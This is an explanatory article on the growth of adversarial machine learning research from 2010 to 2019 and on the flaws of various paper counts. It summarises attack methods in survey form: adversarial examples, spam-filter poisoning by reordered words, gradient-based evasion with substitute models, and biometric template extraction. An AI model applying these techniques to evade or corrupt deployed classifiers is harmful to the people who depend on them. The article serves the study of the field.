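# The growth of AI security research in the 2010s and how it has been counted

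## What AI security research is and how it began

AI security research is the study of deliberate attacks on artificial intelligence systems and of defences against them. Most of it concerns machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn rules from examples instead of being given them by a programmer, and academics usually call the subject adversarial machine learning. Researchers published a handful of papers a year on it at the start of the 2010s and more than a thousand a year by the end of the decade. The measured growth depends partly on which papers are counted as AI security research, and the field's boundaries are not obvious from its name.

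### What an attack is

A machine learning system goes through two stages, training and deployment. During training, an algorithm adjusts a model to fit a set of examples, such as emails that people have marked as spam or legitimate. After deployment, the model handles new inputs. Many models are classifiers, which sort inputs into classes. An attacker can interfere at either stage, or can try to extract secret information from the model without changing its behaviour.

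Interference after deployment usually involves an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered to make the model get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took pictures that an image classifier recognised correctly and changed the pixels so slightly that a person would hardly notice. The classifier then labelled every altered picture in their illustration an ostrich. Given an image x and a wrong label l, they used optimisation to look for the smallest change r for which the classifier f returns f(x + r) = l, while keeping every pixel of x + r within its permitted range. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they approximated it. Researchers call the use of an adversarial example against a deployed model an evasion attack.

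Data poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker corrupts the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spammer who plans to advertise with the line "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The spammer first sends out innocent-looking messages that read "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that ignores word order cannot tell the two apart, so once it has retrained on the innocent version as legitimate mail, it lets the advertisement through. The trick fails if the filter does not retrain in time, and it works less well for words such as "Viagra" that are strong signs of spam on their own.

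In extraction, the attacker typically queries a model and uses the replies to reconstruct either the model or the data behind it. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history and survey of the field, point to attacks on biometric systems that recover a user's stored face or fingerprint template. One way to do this is to submit a guess, alter it repeatedly, and keep the changes that raise the matching score. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a standard vocabulary for the field published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classes the theft of models and the theft of data together as privacy attacks.

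### Two neighbouring subjects

Researchers also use machine learning to protect ordinary computers, for instance to detect intruders on a network. Chan and Lippmann (2006) introduced a set of journal papers under the heading "Machine Learning for Computer Security", in which "attack" mostly means an attack on a computer that the learning system is defending. A search for "attack" together with "machine learning" will return many such papers. This work is hard to separate from research on attacks against AI because many of the first learning systems that anyone attacked were themselves security tools. Chan and Lippmann's introduction even includes an adversarial spam image. NIST still treats the subjects as distinct but overlapping. Its draft Cyber AI Profile of December 2025 has separate focus areas for securing AI systems, using AI in cyber defence, and thwarting cyberattacks that use AI.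 Vassilev and colleagues also leave out conventional attacks on the platforms that AI systems run on.

The other neighbouring field studies accidental failure. A model may go wrong because the camera is dirty or because customers have changed their habits, and researchers use the word "robustness" for resistance to such problems as well as for resistance to an attacker. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of twenty years of work, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) place natural changes in the data outside the field of AI security. Vassilev and colleagues also exclude design flaws that cause failures when no adversary is involved.

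There is a technical reason for the separation. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, observed that methods for drifting data let the data change over time but do not let the change depend on the classifier. An adversary changes the data in response to the classifier. In Szegedy and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits, where pixel values ran from 0 to 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51 percent. Changes designed to cause errors, roughly a sixteenth as large, reduced accuracy to zero. A good result under random noise is therefore weak evidence of security.

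### Work before 2014

Some of the earliest work was theoretical. In work that Vassilev and colleagues date to 1988, Michael Kearns and Ming Li asked how much of the training data an attacker must control to make learning impossible. As Barreno and colleagues describe the result, an attacker who controls at least ε/(1 + ε) of the examples can generally stop a learner from reducing its error rate to ε. For a target error rate of 10 percent, that share is about 9 percent.

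Practical work grew out of spam filtering. By 2004 spammers had learned to add harmless words to their messages and break up suspicious words with punctuation. Dalvi and colleagues modeled this as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Their filter adds up the evidence from each feature of a message and labels the message spam if the total reaches a threshold. Each alteration costs the spammer some sales, because a garbled advertisement sells less. The spammer therefore looks for the least costly set of alterations that gets the message past the filter, and makes none if even that set would cost more than a delivered message is worth. The defender predicts these alterations and designs the filter to account for them. In spam experiments, the resulting filter could greatly outperform one trained in the standard way.

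Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knows the other's parameters. A year later, in *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that the attacker has perfect knowledge, and asked how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to defeat it. They gave efficient methods for reverse engineering linear classifiers, which weigh each feature separately and add up the results. This is close to what is now called model extraction.

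A small community then formed. In 2007 the machine learning conference NIPS hosted a workshop called *Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments for Computer Security*. Its organisers wanted to find out whether spam filtering, intrusion detection and other security applications had problems in common, and to get computer security and machine learning researchers talking to each other.

The community lacked an agreed way of sorting attacks. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues had proposed a taxonomy in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* in 2006, and their 2010 paper extended it. The taxonomy classifies attacks along three axes. An attack either alters the training process ("causative") or exploits a model as it stands ("exploratory"). It either gets harmful input past the classifier or makes the classifier block legitimate input. And it targets either particular inputs or a broad class of them.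 Combining these choices gives eight classes of attack. Barreno and colleagues also placed earlier attacks from the literature in a table of just ten works, dated 1993 to 2008, one of which concerns attacks on systems that do not learn. They were not trying to count the field, but the table gives some sense of how small it was.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), Huang, Joseph and colleagues still called the field "emerging". They described an attack on the spam filter SpamBayes in which the attacker sends the victim emails containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. When the filter is trained on these emails as spam, even a small share of them in the training set makes it block legitimate mail, and the user is likely to switch it off. In 2012 *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* extended attacks on training data, known as poisoning, from simple anomaly detectors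 to a more powerful and widely used type of classifier.

Research on evasion had a similar gap, since known attacks worked mainly on linear classifiers, and some researchers hoped that nonlinear ones would be safer. Biggio and Roli recount that when Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files in 2013, the most aggressive strategy they could think of got only 0.025 percent of malicious files past it. The same year, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, by Biggio, Corona and colleagues, undercut that hope with an attack that worked against neural networks as well as support vector machines. Many classifiers compute a continuous score, high for malicious inputs and low for harmless ones, and the gradient of the score shows which changes to the input lower it fastest. The attack follows the gradient step by step and stays within a fixed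 distance of the original file. If the attacker cannot inspect the classifier, a substitute trained on similar data can supply the gradient. Šrndić and Laskov later used the attack to show that detectors of the kind they had thought robust were vulnerable too.

Szegedy and colleagues made much the same discovery in December 2013 while working on a different problem. According to Biggio and Roli, they were trying to interpret what deep networks (neural networks with many layers) had learned, and looked for the smallest change that would make a network classify one object as another. They expected visible changes to the object or its background, but the changes were almost invisible. They named the results "adversarial examples". Many of these also fooled other networks, including some trained on different data, so the weakness was not limited to one badly trained model. A year later Goodfellow,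 Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the weakness to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks and derived a simple, fast way to generate adversarial examples. The speed probably mattered as much as the explanation, since it made experiments easier for newcomers.

### The dispute over the starting date

Many later authors treat 2014 as the year the field began. Biggio and Roli call this the "primary misconception" about it, and nine years later Tekeste and colleagues still found recent surveys that accept the date. Biggio and Roli have a stake in the matter, because much of the neglected work is their own. But the spam papers, the 2007 workshop and the 2010 taxonomy also support their case, as does a series of workshops on AI and security that reached its tenth edition in 2017. Biggio and Roli add that newcomers rediscovered known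 results. For example, researchers used a substitute model to break a prominent defence of deep networks after Biggio and colleagues had already used the idea against malware detectors.

The literature from before 2014 differs from what came after. Earlier papers typically dealt with attacks on spam filters, malware detectors or network monitors by someone who had something to gain. Later, the typical target was a deep network that recognises images, and much of the interest was in how small a change could fool it. Most of the papers also date from the later period. Biggio and Roli themselves found more than 150 on the subject from the preceding two years alone, and Tekeste and colleagues accept that the field won recognition across computing only from 2014 onwards. It therefore seems that the field began before 2014 but started to expand at roughly that time. Some researchers from the later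 period acknowledge their debt to the earlier work. Carlini (2018) puts Biggio and colleagues' paper first in a reading list on evasion attacks.

### The steps of a count

Biggio and Roli found their 150 papers on arXiv, the open online repository where most machine learning researchers post their work. A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before, or without, peer review. Many preprints later appear at a conference or in a journal, so the same work can have two versions with different dates. The set of papers used for a count is called its corpus. Building a corpus and counting it involves defining the subject, then retrieving candidate papers, screening them, dating them, labeling them and adding them up, and the field's history complicates every step.

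Counting AI security papers requires first defining the field, and experts have changed their definitions. Barreno and colleagues' 2010 taxonomy did not include the theft of confidential information, which Huang and colleagues added in 2011. A count that strictly applied the 2010 taxonomy would omit research on extraction. A search of titles and abstracts for the word "adversarial" would also miss a central paper, the one in which Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples".

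Tekeste and colleagues searched four databases for phrases such as "evasion attack" and "poisoning attack" and collected 437 candidates. They removed 25 duplicates, screened the remaining 412 for relevance, and ended with a bibliography of 253 references. Their criteria favoured novel or highly cited work, which suits a survey but doesn't measure the size of the field. By November 2019, Carlini was linking to a list of more than 1,000 papers on adversarial examples alone.

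A paper's year can depend on whether it is dated by arXiv posting or by peer-reviewed publication. Szegedy and colleagues' paper was posted to arXiv in 2013, but Biggio and Roli's timeline, which uses peer-reviewed publication, lists it under 2014. Biggio and colleagues' evasion paper was published in 2013 but reached arXiv only in August 2017, so a count by arXiv date places it well after work that it preceded.

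Applying labels such as "attack", "defence", "evasion" or "poisoning" requires judgement, and specialists disagree. Vassilev and colleagues list Kearns and Li's work as an early instance of evasion, whereas Barreno and colleagues classify it under attacks on training data, a label that fits its content better.

Vassilev and colleagues report more than 11,354 references on arXiv between 2021 and July 2024, but give no search terms or screening rule. Comparing this figure with Carlini's 1,000 suggests enormous growth, but some unknown part of the difference comes from a wider definition of the field.

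## The year-by-year count for 2010 to 2019

Adversa's *The Road to Secure and Trusted AI*, published in April 2021, counts AI security papers for every year of the 2010s. Adversa is an Israeli company that sells AI security services, and its chief executive, Alex Polyakov, and chief technology officer, Eugene Neelou, wrote the report. They collected arXiv papers on attacks against AI systems and on defences, and counted 1,932 for the decade.

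| Year | Papers | Running total | Share of the 2010–2019 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 4 | 4 | 0.2% |
| 2011 | 3 | 7 | 0.2% |
| 2012 | 2 | 9 | 0.1% |
| 2013 | 5 | 14 | 0.3% |
| 2014 | 5 | 19 | 0.3% |
| 2015 | 20 | 39 | 1.0% |
| 2016 | 56 | 95 | 2.9% |
| 2017 | 218 | 313 | 11.3% |
| 2018 | 617 | 930 | 31.9% |
| 2019 | 1,002 | 1,932 | 51.9% |
| 2020 (provisional) | over 1,500 | over 3,432 | outside the decade |

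The running totals and shares are based on Adversa's yearly figures, which add up to 1,932 papers, matching the dataset size the company gives. About 52 percent of the papers date from 2019, and 84 percent from 2018 and 2019 together. The first five years account for 19 papers, or 1 percent.

The counts for 2010 to 2014 are so small that one paper more or less changes a year's figure by 20 to 50 percent, so the fall from four papers in 2010 to two in 2012 is not evidence that interest declined. Adversa's figures are the same for 2013 and 2014 and first jump in 2015, although Adversa says that fast growth started in 2014, after Szegedy and colleagues' paper on adversarial examples. A delay of about a year is plausible, since other researchers had to read the paper, run experiments and write them up. The jump may also have come in 2015 because Goodfellow and colleagues' faster method of generating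 adversarial examples only came out at the end of 2014. Twenty papers are too few to show which of these mattered more.

Adversa offered the 2020 figure, unlike the others, as a preview of a follow-up report and warned that it might change. Neelou says in Adversa's press release that the project began more than a year before publication, which probably explains why the full analysis stops at 2019.

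### Which papers Adversa included

Polyakov and Neelou wanted to measure trends in research interest rather than assess peer-reviewed work. They chose arXiv because it was the largest open collection of non-peer-reviewed research, and used other sources only to check and enrich the data. The count therefore omits papers that appeared in a journal or at a conference but never on arXiv.

This choice probably affects the early years most, because fewer machine learning researchers used arXiv then. arXiv's machine learning category had 131 entries on all subjects in *Authors and titles for 2008*, 230 in *Authors and titles for 2009* and 334 in *Authors and titles for 2010*. Some of that growth presumably came from more researchers posting their papers on arXiv rather than from more research. This would make Adversa's curve steeper than the growth of the research itself.

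Adversa also required papers to imply malicious intent. It left out papers that use adversarial examples for other purposes, such as explaining how a model works, as well as work on the general robustness of safety-critical systems and the control of superintelligent AI. Papers on fairness, accountability and transparency counted only if they covered attacks or defences. Under this rule, a study of how an attacker could manipulate a lending model's decisions would count, but a study of whether the model treats two groups equally would not. NIST draws a similar boundary by excluding failures without an adversary.

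Many papers are easy to classify. The 2010 listing includes "Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers", by Blaine Nelson and colleagues, which is presumably one of the four papers Adversa counted for that year. It also includes a paper on detecting network intrusions with a support vector machine, which falls outside the subject.

Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on adversarial examples so that it learns to handle them correctly, is harder to classify. Adversa counted such work as a defence against attackers but excluded it if the aim was general robustness. Two papers could thus report very similar experiments and only one be counted, because their authors describe different motives. Even Szegedy and colleagues' paper is a doubtful case under a strict reading of the rule, since it grew out of an attempt to understand what neural networks learn. Adversa nevertheless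 treats it as the start of the field's rapid growth.

Polyakov and Neelou call their collection "what we believe is a complete list", but they report no test of its completeness. Their methodology section does not state what search terms they used, how many candidates they rejected, how many people judged each paper, or how often those people disagreed. The count's precision (the share of counted papers that belong to the subject) and recall (the share of all papers on the subject that Adversa found) are therefore unknown. The count could make the field look too small by missing relevant papers or too large by including irrelevant ones.

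One outside figure allows a rough check of Adversa's count. In December 2017, Biggio and Roli reported more than 150 arXiv papers from the previous two years. Adversa has 56 papers for 2016 and 218 for 2017, a total of 274. The two figures are compatible, because "more than 150" is only a lower limit and Biggio and Roli may have stopped counting before the end of the year. They may also have meant only papers on defences, since their remark is a footnote to a sentence about countermeasures. By Adversa's labels, slightly under half of the decade's papers are defences, which would suggest about 130 for those two years. On either reading, both sources put the output in the hundreds by then, but their figures are not close enough to confirm Adversa's exact numbers.

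### What the date rule does

Adversa assigned each paper to the year its authors first submitted it to arXiv, even if a journal had published it earlier. Later revisions did not change the year or add to the count. arXiv records the date of every submission, so two people who apply the rule to the same paper will get the same year.

Adversa's rule also gives a sensible date for a preprint that appears on arXiv before its conference, since that is the day other researchers could first read it. The date is too late when authors post a paper to arXiv long after publishing it elsewhere. For example, the 2013 evasion paper by Biggio and colleagues falls under 2017.

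The same research group posted other old papers at about that time. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2014), Biggio, Fumera and Roli described how designers could test a classifier before use by simulating attacks. Their method starts from a model of the adversary's goal, knowledge and ability to alter data, and they tried it on spam filtering, biometric authentication and network intrusion detection. The paper came out in an engineering journal in April 2014 and on arXiv in September 2017. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2016) is about making linear classifiers harder to evade while still letting them run without much computation. It began as a workshop paper, and Biggio submitted it to arXiv on 31 August 2017.

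All three papers fit Adversa's definition of the subject. If its dataset includes them, dating them by first publication would raise the figures for 2013 and 2014 from five to six each, raise the figure for 2016 from 56 to 57, and lower the figure for 2017 from 218 to 215. The 2017 figure would fall by only 1.4 percent, while the 2013 and 2014 figures would each rise by 20 percent.

Comparisons that start from an early year are sensitive to such small corrections. Adversa's figures imply that output grew about 44-fold between 2013 and 2017. Moving the three papers to their original years reduces the growth to about 36-fold, almost entirely because one of them moves to 2013.

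A paper's arXiv date can be later than its first public appearance but never earlier, so the errors only move papers from earlier years to later ones. This makes the growth look more sudden than it was. Three papers from one group do not show how common late posting was, but late posting cannot explain the rise from 218 papers in 2017 to 1,002 in 2019. That would have required researchers to post hundreds of old papers on a subject that had produced few.

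### Two years against two decades

Adversa's best-known claim is that researchers published more on AI security in the past two years than in the previous two decades. The company does not specify the two years, but they are most likely 2019 and 2020, since the report came out in April 2021 and its chart runs to 2020. The previous two decades would then be 1999 to 2018.

For 2019 and 2020 Adversa has at least 1,002 + 1,500 = 2,502 papers. For 2010 to 2018 it has 930. It counted nothing from before 2010, so the comparison covers only nine of the twenty earlier years. The claim would fail if the missing years, 1999 to 2009, held enough papers to close the gap:

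2,502 − 930 = 1,572.

If there were 1,572 earlier papers, the two periods would have equal counts, and any more would make the claim false. If Adversa instead meant 2018 and 2019, the comparison is between 1,619 papers and 313, and 1,306 papers from before 2010 would make the counts equal.

arXiv cannot have held that many. Even if its machine learning category had received as many papers in every year from 1999 as it did in 2009, it would have had 2,530 in total, and more than three in five would have had to be about attacks on AI systems. In reality the category was smaller in 2008 and mostly dealt with other things. Security papers may also sit in other categories, but hardly in such numbers. The true figure was not zero either. One entry from March 2009, by Xiang Yan and Benjamin Van Roy, concerns the "manipulation robustness" of collaborative filtering, the technique by which websites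 recommend products on the basis of other people's ratings.

Most early work appeared outside arXiv, so a fairer test would include conferences and journals. Adversa dates the first research in the field to 2004, as do Biggio and Roli, although both also mention older ideas and attacks, such as fake fingerprints made from plastic-like materials. If nearly all of the early papers date from 2004 to 2009, a total of 1,572 would mean about 262 a year, which is more than Adversa found for 2017, when the subject was already popular.

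The known early literature suggests a much smaller number. Barreno and colleagues' table of earlier attacks listed ten works. Biggio and Roli, who wanted to draw attention to neglected research, cite about thirty papers for attacks, evaluation methods and defences developed independently of the work on deep networks, and some of those papers date from after 2010. Neither list was meant to be exhaustive, but the early literature would have to be dozens of times larger than both to put the claim in doubt. Including conferences and journals would also raise the count for 2019 and 2020, so the early literature would have to be larger still.

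The claim is therefore almost certainly true, even though Adversa did not measure it. It is also less remarkable than it sounds, because if a field's output keeps doubling in less than two years, each two-year period will produce more than all the years before it, whether those number nine or twenty. Adversa's data directly support a different and in some ways stronger claim, that 2019 alone produced more papers (1,002) than the previous nine years combined.

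Neelou and Polyakov worded their claim more carefully in *The History of Adversarial AI*, a set of conference slides from 2021. They counted over 4,000 papers "so far" and said that over half had appeared in the past two years. This compares recent papers with the rest of the collection and makes no claim about decades that nobody counted. It understates the concentration, since by the report's figures at least 73 percent of the papers up to 2020 appeared in the last two years.

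### Errors in the retelling

One entry on the timeline of milestones in Adversa's report is "Over 3500 works on adversarial machine learning are published". This is a running total. There were 1,932 papers in the 2010s and more than 1,500 in 2020, so the total would reach 3,500 if 2020 produced about 1,570. An earlier entry, for "around 40 research papers", is also a running total. No single year had about 40 papers, but the running total reached 39 in 2015.

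The confusion began with two press releases that Adversa issued on 21 April 2021. The first compares two years of papers with two decades and ends the comparison with the running total, "totaling over 3500 papers". The number could refer to the two years, the two decades or both. The second, *Exclusive Secure and Trusted AI Report in Response to EU AI Regulations* (2021), repeats the comparison and adds "they have amounted to 3500", which most readers would probably take to mean the papers of the past two years. Help Net Security's *AI industry alarmingly unprepared for real-world attacks* reproduced the sentence from the first release almost word for word and kept the ambiguity.

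Biometric Update's *Research into making AI safe soars* wrongly reported that 3,500 papers came from the last two years of the period 2010 to 2020. The report's chart shows just over 2,500 for those years, so the article overstated the count by about 1,000 papers, or 40 percent. The article also followed the press releases in describing the papers as government, academic and industry research, but Neelou told another outlet that the collection came mostly from academia.

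The security news site Dark Reading reported in *Expect an Increase in Attacks on AI Systems* that more than 1,500 papers were published in 2019, up from 56 in 2016. The 2016 figure is right, but the figure for 2019 is 1,002, and 1,500 belongs to 2020. The error turns an 18-fold increase over three years into one of about 27-fold. It also contradicts the article's opening, which correctly gives nearly 2,000 papers for the decade. More than 1,500 papers in 2019 would leave fewer than 500 for the other nine years, but Adversa counted 617 in 2018 alone.

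The layout of Adversa's chart may have contributed to this mistake. The report covers the decade that ended in 2019, but the chart places a provisional bar for 2020 next to the ten finished years. SoS-VO, a security research site, summarized the article in *Expect an Increase in Attacks on AI Systems* and repeated the correct figure of nearly 2,000.

Both errors make recent growth look larger than Adversa measured. The two articles also conflict, although both rest on the same chart. One implies that 3,500 papers appeared in 2019 and 2020 together, and the other that more than 1,500 appeared in 2019 alone.

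### Adversa's commercial interest

Adversa had a reason to want the field to look large and urgent, because it offers services such as security awareness, risk assessment and the design of defences. In its report, the company forecasts an AI security market of 2 to 6 billion dollars by 2025 and calls the AI industry "terrifyingly unprepared" for attacks. Biometric Update pointed out that the report was part of Adversa's marketing and that large parts of it were based on the opinions of the company's own team.

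That criticism applies more to some parts of the report than to others. Polyakov and Neelou say they chose the milestones and real-world incidents by their own judgement. Their list of incidents is looser than their count of papers. It includes a Tesla that crashed because its software did not recognise a van, and an LG home robot that stopped responding during a demonstration. Neither involved an attacker, so a paper about similar failures would not have met the report's condition of malicious intent. The claim about two decades is also a choice of presentation, and it is more striking than the comparison the data support.

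Adversa had less room for such choices in the yearly count. It could not influence how many papers researchers wrote or when they submitted them to arXiv. Its rules also excluded papers that appeared only in journals or at conferences, research on general robustness, and most research on fairness, all of which a company seeking only the highest number could have included.

Its staff did, however, decide which borderline papers to accept, and a generous approach would have raised the total. That alone would not have created growth, because if the same share of papers in every year did not belong, each figure would be too high by the same proportion and the growth rate would not change. The staff would have exaggerated the growth only if they were more lenient with recent papers than with older ones. They could have done this without meaning to mislead, since the later papers include more work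 on the border between security and general robustness.

Even under the extreme assumption that half of the papers counted for 2018 and 2019 did not belong, while all those from earlier years did, about 309 papers would remain for 2018 and 501 for 2019. Both figures would still exceed the full count of 218 for 2017, and the 2019 figure would be 25 times the count for 2015.

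## Counting by search words and by citation links

Most other counts of AI security research follow a rule that others can repeat. The simplest rule is to search a database for certain words and count the results. Another is to sort papers into groups that cite one another and count the groups that deal with the subject. Both produce errors, some of which change from year to year and so distort the measured growth.

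### Precision and recall

Precision and recall, which Adversa did not report for its count, are both ratios:

precision = relevant papers retrieved ÷ all papers retrieved

recall = relevant papers retrieved ÷ all relevant papers that exist

Suppose there are 1,000 papers on a subject, and a search returns 800 papers, 600 of which belong to it. The precision is 600/800, or 75 percent, and the recall is 600/1,000, or 60 percent. The count of 800 is closer to the truth than the recall would suggest, because the 200 irrelevant papers partly make up for the 400 missing ones. In general,

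count = true number × recall ÷ precision.

If recall rises over the years, or precision falls, the count will exaggerate the growth.

Researchers can estimate precision by reading a random sample of the results. Recall is harder to estimate, because nobody has a complete list to compare with. A partial check is to look through the reference lists of the papers found for any the search missed. *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (2025) reviews 289 publications on the security uses of generative adversarial networks, 266 found through six databases and 23 through reference lists. The recall of the database searches was therefore at most 92 percent, and probably lower, since reference lists miss papers too.

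A search's precision depends on the question as well as on the search words. *SoK* (2023), a review of attacks on systems that detect network intrusions, began with a search for "adversarial" combined with words such as "attack", "defense" and "perturbation", mainly in a database run by the publisher Elsevier. After screening, 82 records remained, or 9 percent of the results. The reviewers wanted only papers about network intrusion detection, so they would have rejected a paper on fooling image classifiers, which a count of AI security research should include. For such a count, the precision of the same search was presumably much higher than 9 percent.

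### A phrase search on arXiv

For his 2020 TechTalks article *Machine learning adversarial attacks are a ticking time bomb*, later republished by KDnuggets, the journalist Ben Dickson searched arXiv for papers whose abstracts mention "adversarial attacks" or "adversarial examples". He found none for 2014 and around 1,100 for 2020.

The figure for 2014 is wrong if papers are counted by the year they first appeared. Goodfellow and colleagues submitted their paper in December 2014, and the first sentence of its abstract contains the phrase "adversarial examples". The same month, Gu and Rigazio (2014) used the phrase in the title and abstract of *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*.

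The most likely explanation is that the search dated papers by their latest version. arXiv stores the dates of each paper's first and latest versions. Goodfellow and colleagues revised their paper in March 2015, and Gu and Rigazio revised theirs that April. A search by latest version would place both papers in 2015 and could well return nothing for 2014. It would also move some papers from 2019 into 2020, so the error might not be limited to the early years. Dickson doesn't say which date the search used.

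Dickson's search would miss Szegedy and colleagues' paper under any date rule, since the paper's abstract contains neither phrase. It would also miss most earlier research, because nobody had yet coined the term. The search finds almost none of the relevant papers from before 2014, though Adversa found 14 for 2010 to 2013. Because the search starts from such a low count, the growth it measures is partly growth in the use of a phrase.

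The 2020 figure is too low because Dickson's article came out on 16 December, with 15 days of the year left. At the same daily rate, the full-year total would have been about 1,150 papers. In January 2021, The Next Web reprinted the article as *Adversarial attacks are a ticking time bomb, but no one cares* without updating the number, so readers would naturally have taken it for a full-year count.

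Two missing weeks cannot explain the gap between Dickson's 1,150 papers for 2020 and the more than 1,500 that Adversa gives. Most of the gap probably comes from the choice of search phrases, since a paper on data poisoning or model theft need not contain either one. Even if every paper Dickson found was also on Adversa's list, those papers would make up only about three quarters of it.

Dickson's search of the National Vulnerability Database, NIST's catalogue of more than 145,000 known software flaws, shows the same weakness on a small scale. The phrases returned no results, while "machine learning" returned five. Most of these were ordinary flaws in software that happened to contain machine learning, but one allowed an attacker to copy a model, which is a case of extraction.

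### False hits

Searching for the single word "adversarial" would find more of the relevant papers, but it would also return many papers on other subjects. Many of these concern generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial data, such as pictures of faces, and another tries to distinguish it from real data. Each network improves by competing with the other. "Adversarial" refers to this competition, and most applications don't involve attacks.

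Goodfellow also led the team that introduced generative adversarial networks in 2014, so the two literatures grew over the same years. If papers on these networks made up a growing share of the results, the search would become less precise, and a count based on the single word "adversarial" would overstate the growth of AI security research.

Excluding every paper that contains "generative adversarial" would only partly solve the problem, because it could also remove papers on AI security. Attackers can use such networks to produce adversarial examples, and defenders can use them to train more resistant models. *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity*, for example, is hard to sort automatically. Its title suggests AI security, but it is about using these networks to detect and reduce threats, which may target a machine learning model or an ordinary computer. Someone would have to read the 289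 publications to sort them.

Longer search phrases also return some false hits, such as papers that use adversarial training only to improve accuracy. Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced a network's error rate on ordinary handwritten digits from 0.94 percent to 0.84 percent.

### The effect of changing vocabulary

The best evidence on how word use changes over time comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research institute at Georgetown University. In *Who Cares About Trust?*, Toney and Probasco (2023) looked for research on trustworthy AI, a much broader subject than AI security. They searched the English titles and abstracts of AI papers from 2010 to 2021 for 13 terms from a NIST framework for managing AI risks, including "robustness", "safety", "security", "privacy" and "fairness". At least one term appeared in 322,209 papers,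 or 14 percent of the AI papers in CSET's collection.

Toney and Probasco used these results only as a guide to where research on trustworthy AI might be, because they did not regard all the papers as relevant. "Security" also appears in papers about using AI for food security, and in earlier work they had found "safety" in papers about checking whether cyclists wear helmets.

For this they used research clusters, which are groups of papers that a program puts together because they cite one another. CSET's *Map of Science* then had more than 120,000 clusters across all of science. Toney and Probasco kept the 18 in which at least 25 percent of the papers contained one of their terms, and labelled six of these "adversarial attacks". One of the six covers small changes to inputs that fool deep networks, one covers poisoning, one covers attacks on language models, and the other three cover ways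 of deceiving face or iris recognition.

In the cluster on fooling deep networks, the share of papers containing one of the 13 terms rose from 25 percent to 57 percent from about 2017 onwards. Suppose researchers in this cluster had published exactly 1,000 papers every year. A keyword search would have found 250 at the start of the period and 570 at the end. The count would have grown by a factor of

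57 ÷ 25 = 2.28

with no growth in the research at all. If the literature did grow, the keyword count would multiply the true growth by 2.28.

This adds an average of about 23 percent a year from 2017 to 2021. A literature that really doubled every twelve months would seem to double about every nine months.

The exact factor applies only to these terms and this cluster. Some of the change may also reflect what researchers studied, since papers on defences are more likely than papers on attacks to mention robustness. The effect is too small to explain the whole boom. Adversa's yearly count grew 4.6-fold between 2017 and 2019, and about half of that growth would remain even if the entire shift in vocabulary had happened in those two years and had fully affected its selection.

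Over the whole period, half of the papers in the cluster contained none of the 13 terms. Since the cluster is almost entirely about AI security, a search for those terms would have had a recall of about 50 percent on it. Szegedy and colleagues' paper did match, but by accident. Toney and Probasco list it under "interpretable", presumably because the word "uninterpretable" appears in its abstract, where it describes the solutions that deep networks learn.

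Papers in the 18 clusters cite this paper 3,674 times, so a method based on citations would find it whatever words its abstract contained.

### From 42 clusters to eight

An earlier CSET study, Toner and Acharya's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022), used clusters to estimate how many relevant papers there were. It covered robustness, interpretability (understanding how models work) and reward learning (having a system infer its goals from people), and drew on six collections, including arXiv, the commercial database Web of Science and a large Chinese one.

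They began with a list of keywords for each area. The keywords for robustness included "adversarial example", "adversarial learning", "machine learning security" and "error correction". They left out "distributional shift", a term for data that differ from the training data, because researchers use it throughout machine learning. They then selected the 42 clusters in which at least 5 percent of the papers contained a keyword from any of the lists and at least half of the papers were about AI.

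The 5 percent threshold was deliberately low. It let in clusters whose authors mostly used other words, along with many that had nothing to do with safety. One irrelevant subject was spelling correction, probably picked up by the search term "error correction". Toner and Acharya read 20 to 30 recent titles from each cluster and kept 13 clusters. They then judged a random sample of papers from each of these by title and abstract, and dropped the cluster if less than 40 percent of the sample was relevant. This left eight clusters. The five they dropped were all candidates for interpretability, and only 12 to 28 percent of the papers sampled from each were relevant.

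Three of the eight concern robustness. The table's last column is the number of papers in each cluster multiplied by the estimated share that are relevant.

| Subject of the cluster | Papers | Estimated relevant share | Estimated relevant papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating adversarial examples and defending against them | 4,406 | 96% | 4,230 |
| Adversarial examples, data poisoning and backdoor attacks, with some use of AI in cybersecurity | 967 | 82% | 793 |
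| Testing and verifying machine learning systems, with some work on adversarial examples | 781 | 79% | 617 |
| Total | 6,154 | 92% | 5,640 |

A backdoor attack is a form of poisoning that makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker.

Toner and Acharya give each share to within 10 percentage points. If all three were too high or too low by that much, the corrected total of about 5,640 papers could be as low as about 5,000 or as high as about 6,000. The judgements of relevance are also open to some doubt, since the relevant share for one of the reward learning clusters is 81 percent in the main text and 56 percent in the appendix. The robustness figures are the same in both places.

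The definition creates a larger uncertainty. Toner and Acharya counted a paper as relevant if it dealt with robustness, which for them includes accidental failures as well as deliberate attacks. This matters most for the cluster on testing and verification. Toney and Probasco later placed its nearest equivalent under "deep learning" instead of "adversarial attacks". Excluding the testing and verification cluster lowers the estimate to about 5,020 papers. The cluster on adversarial examples, whose subject most closely matches AI security research, accounts for about 4,230 on its own.

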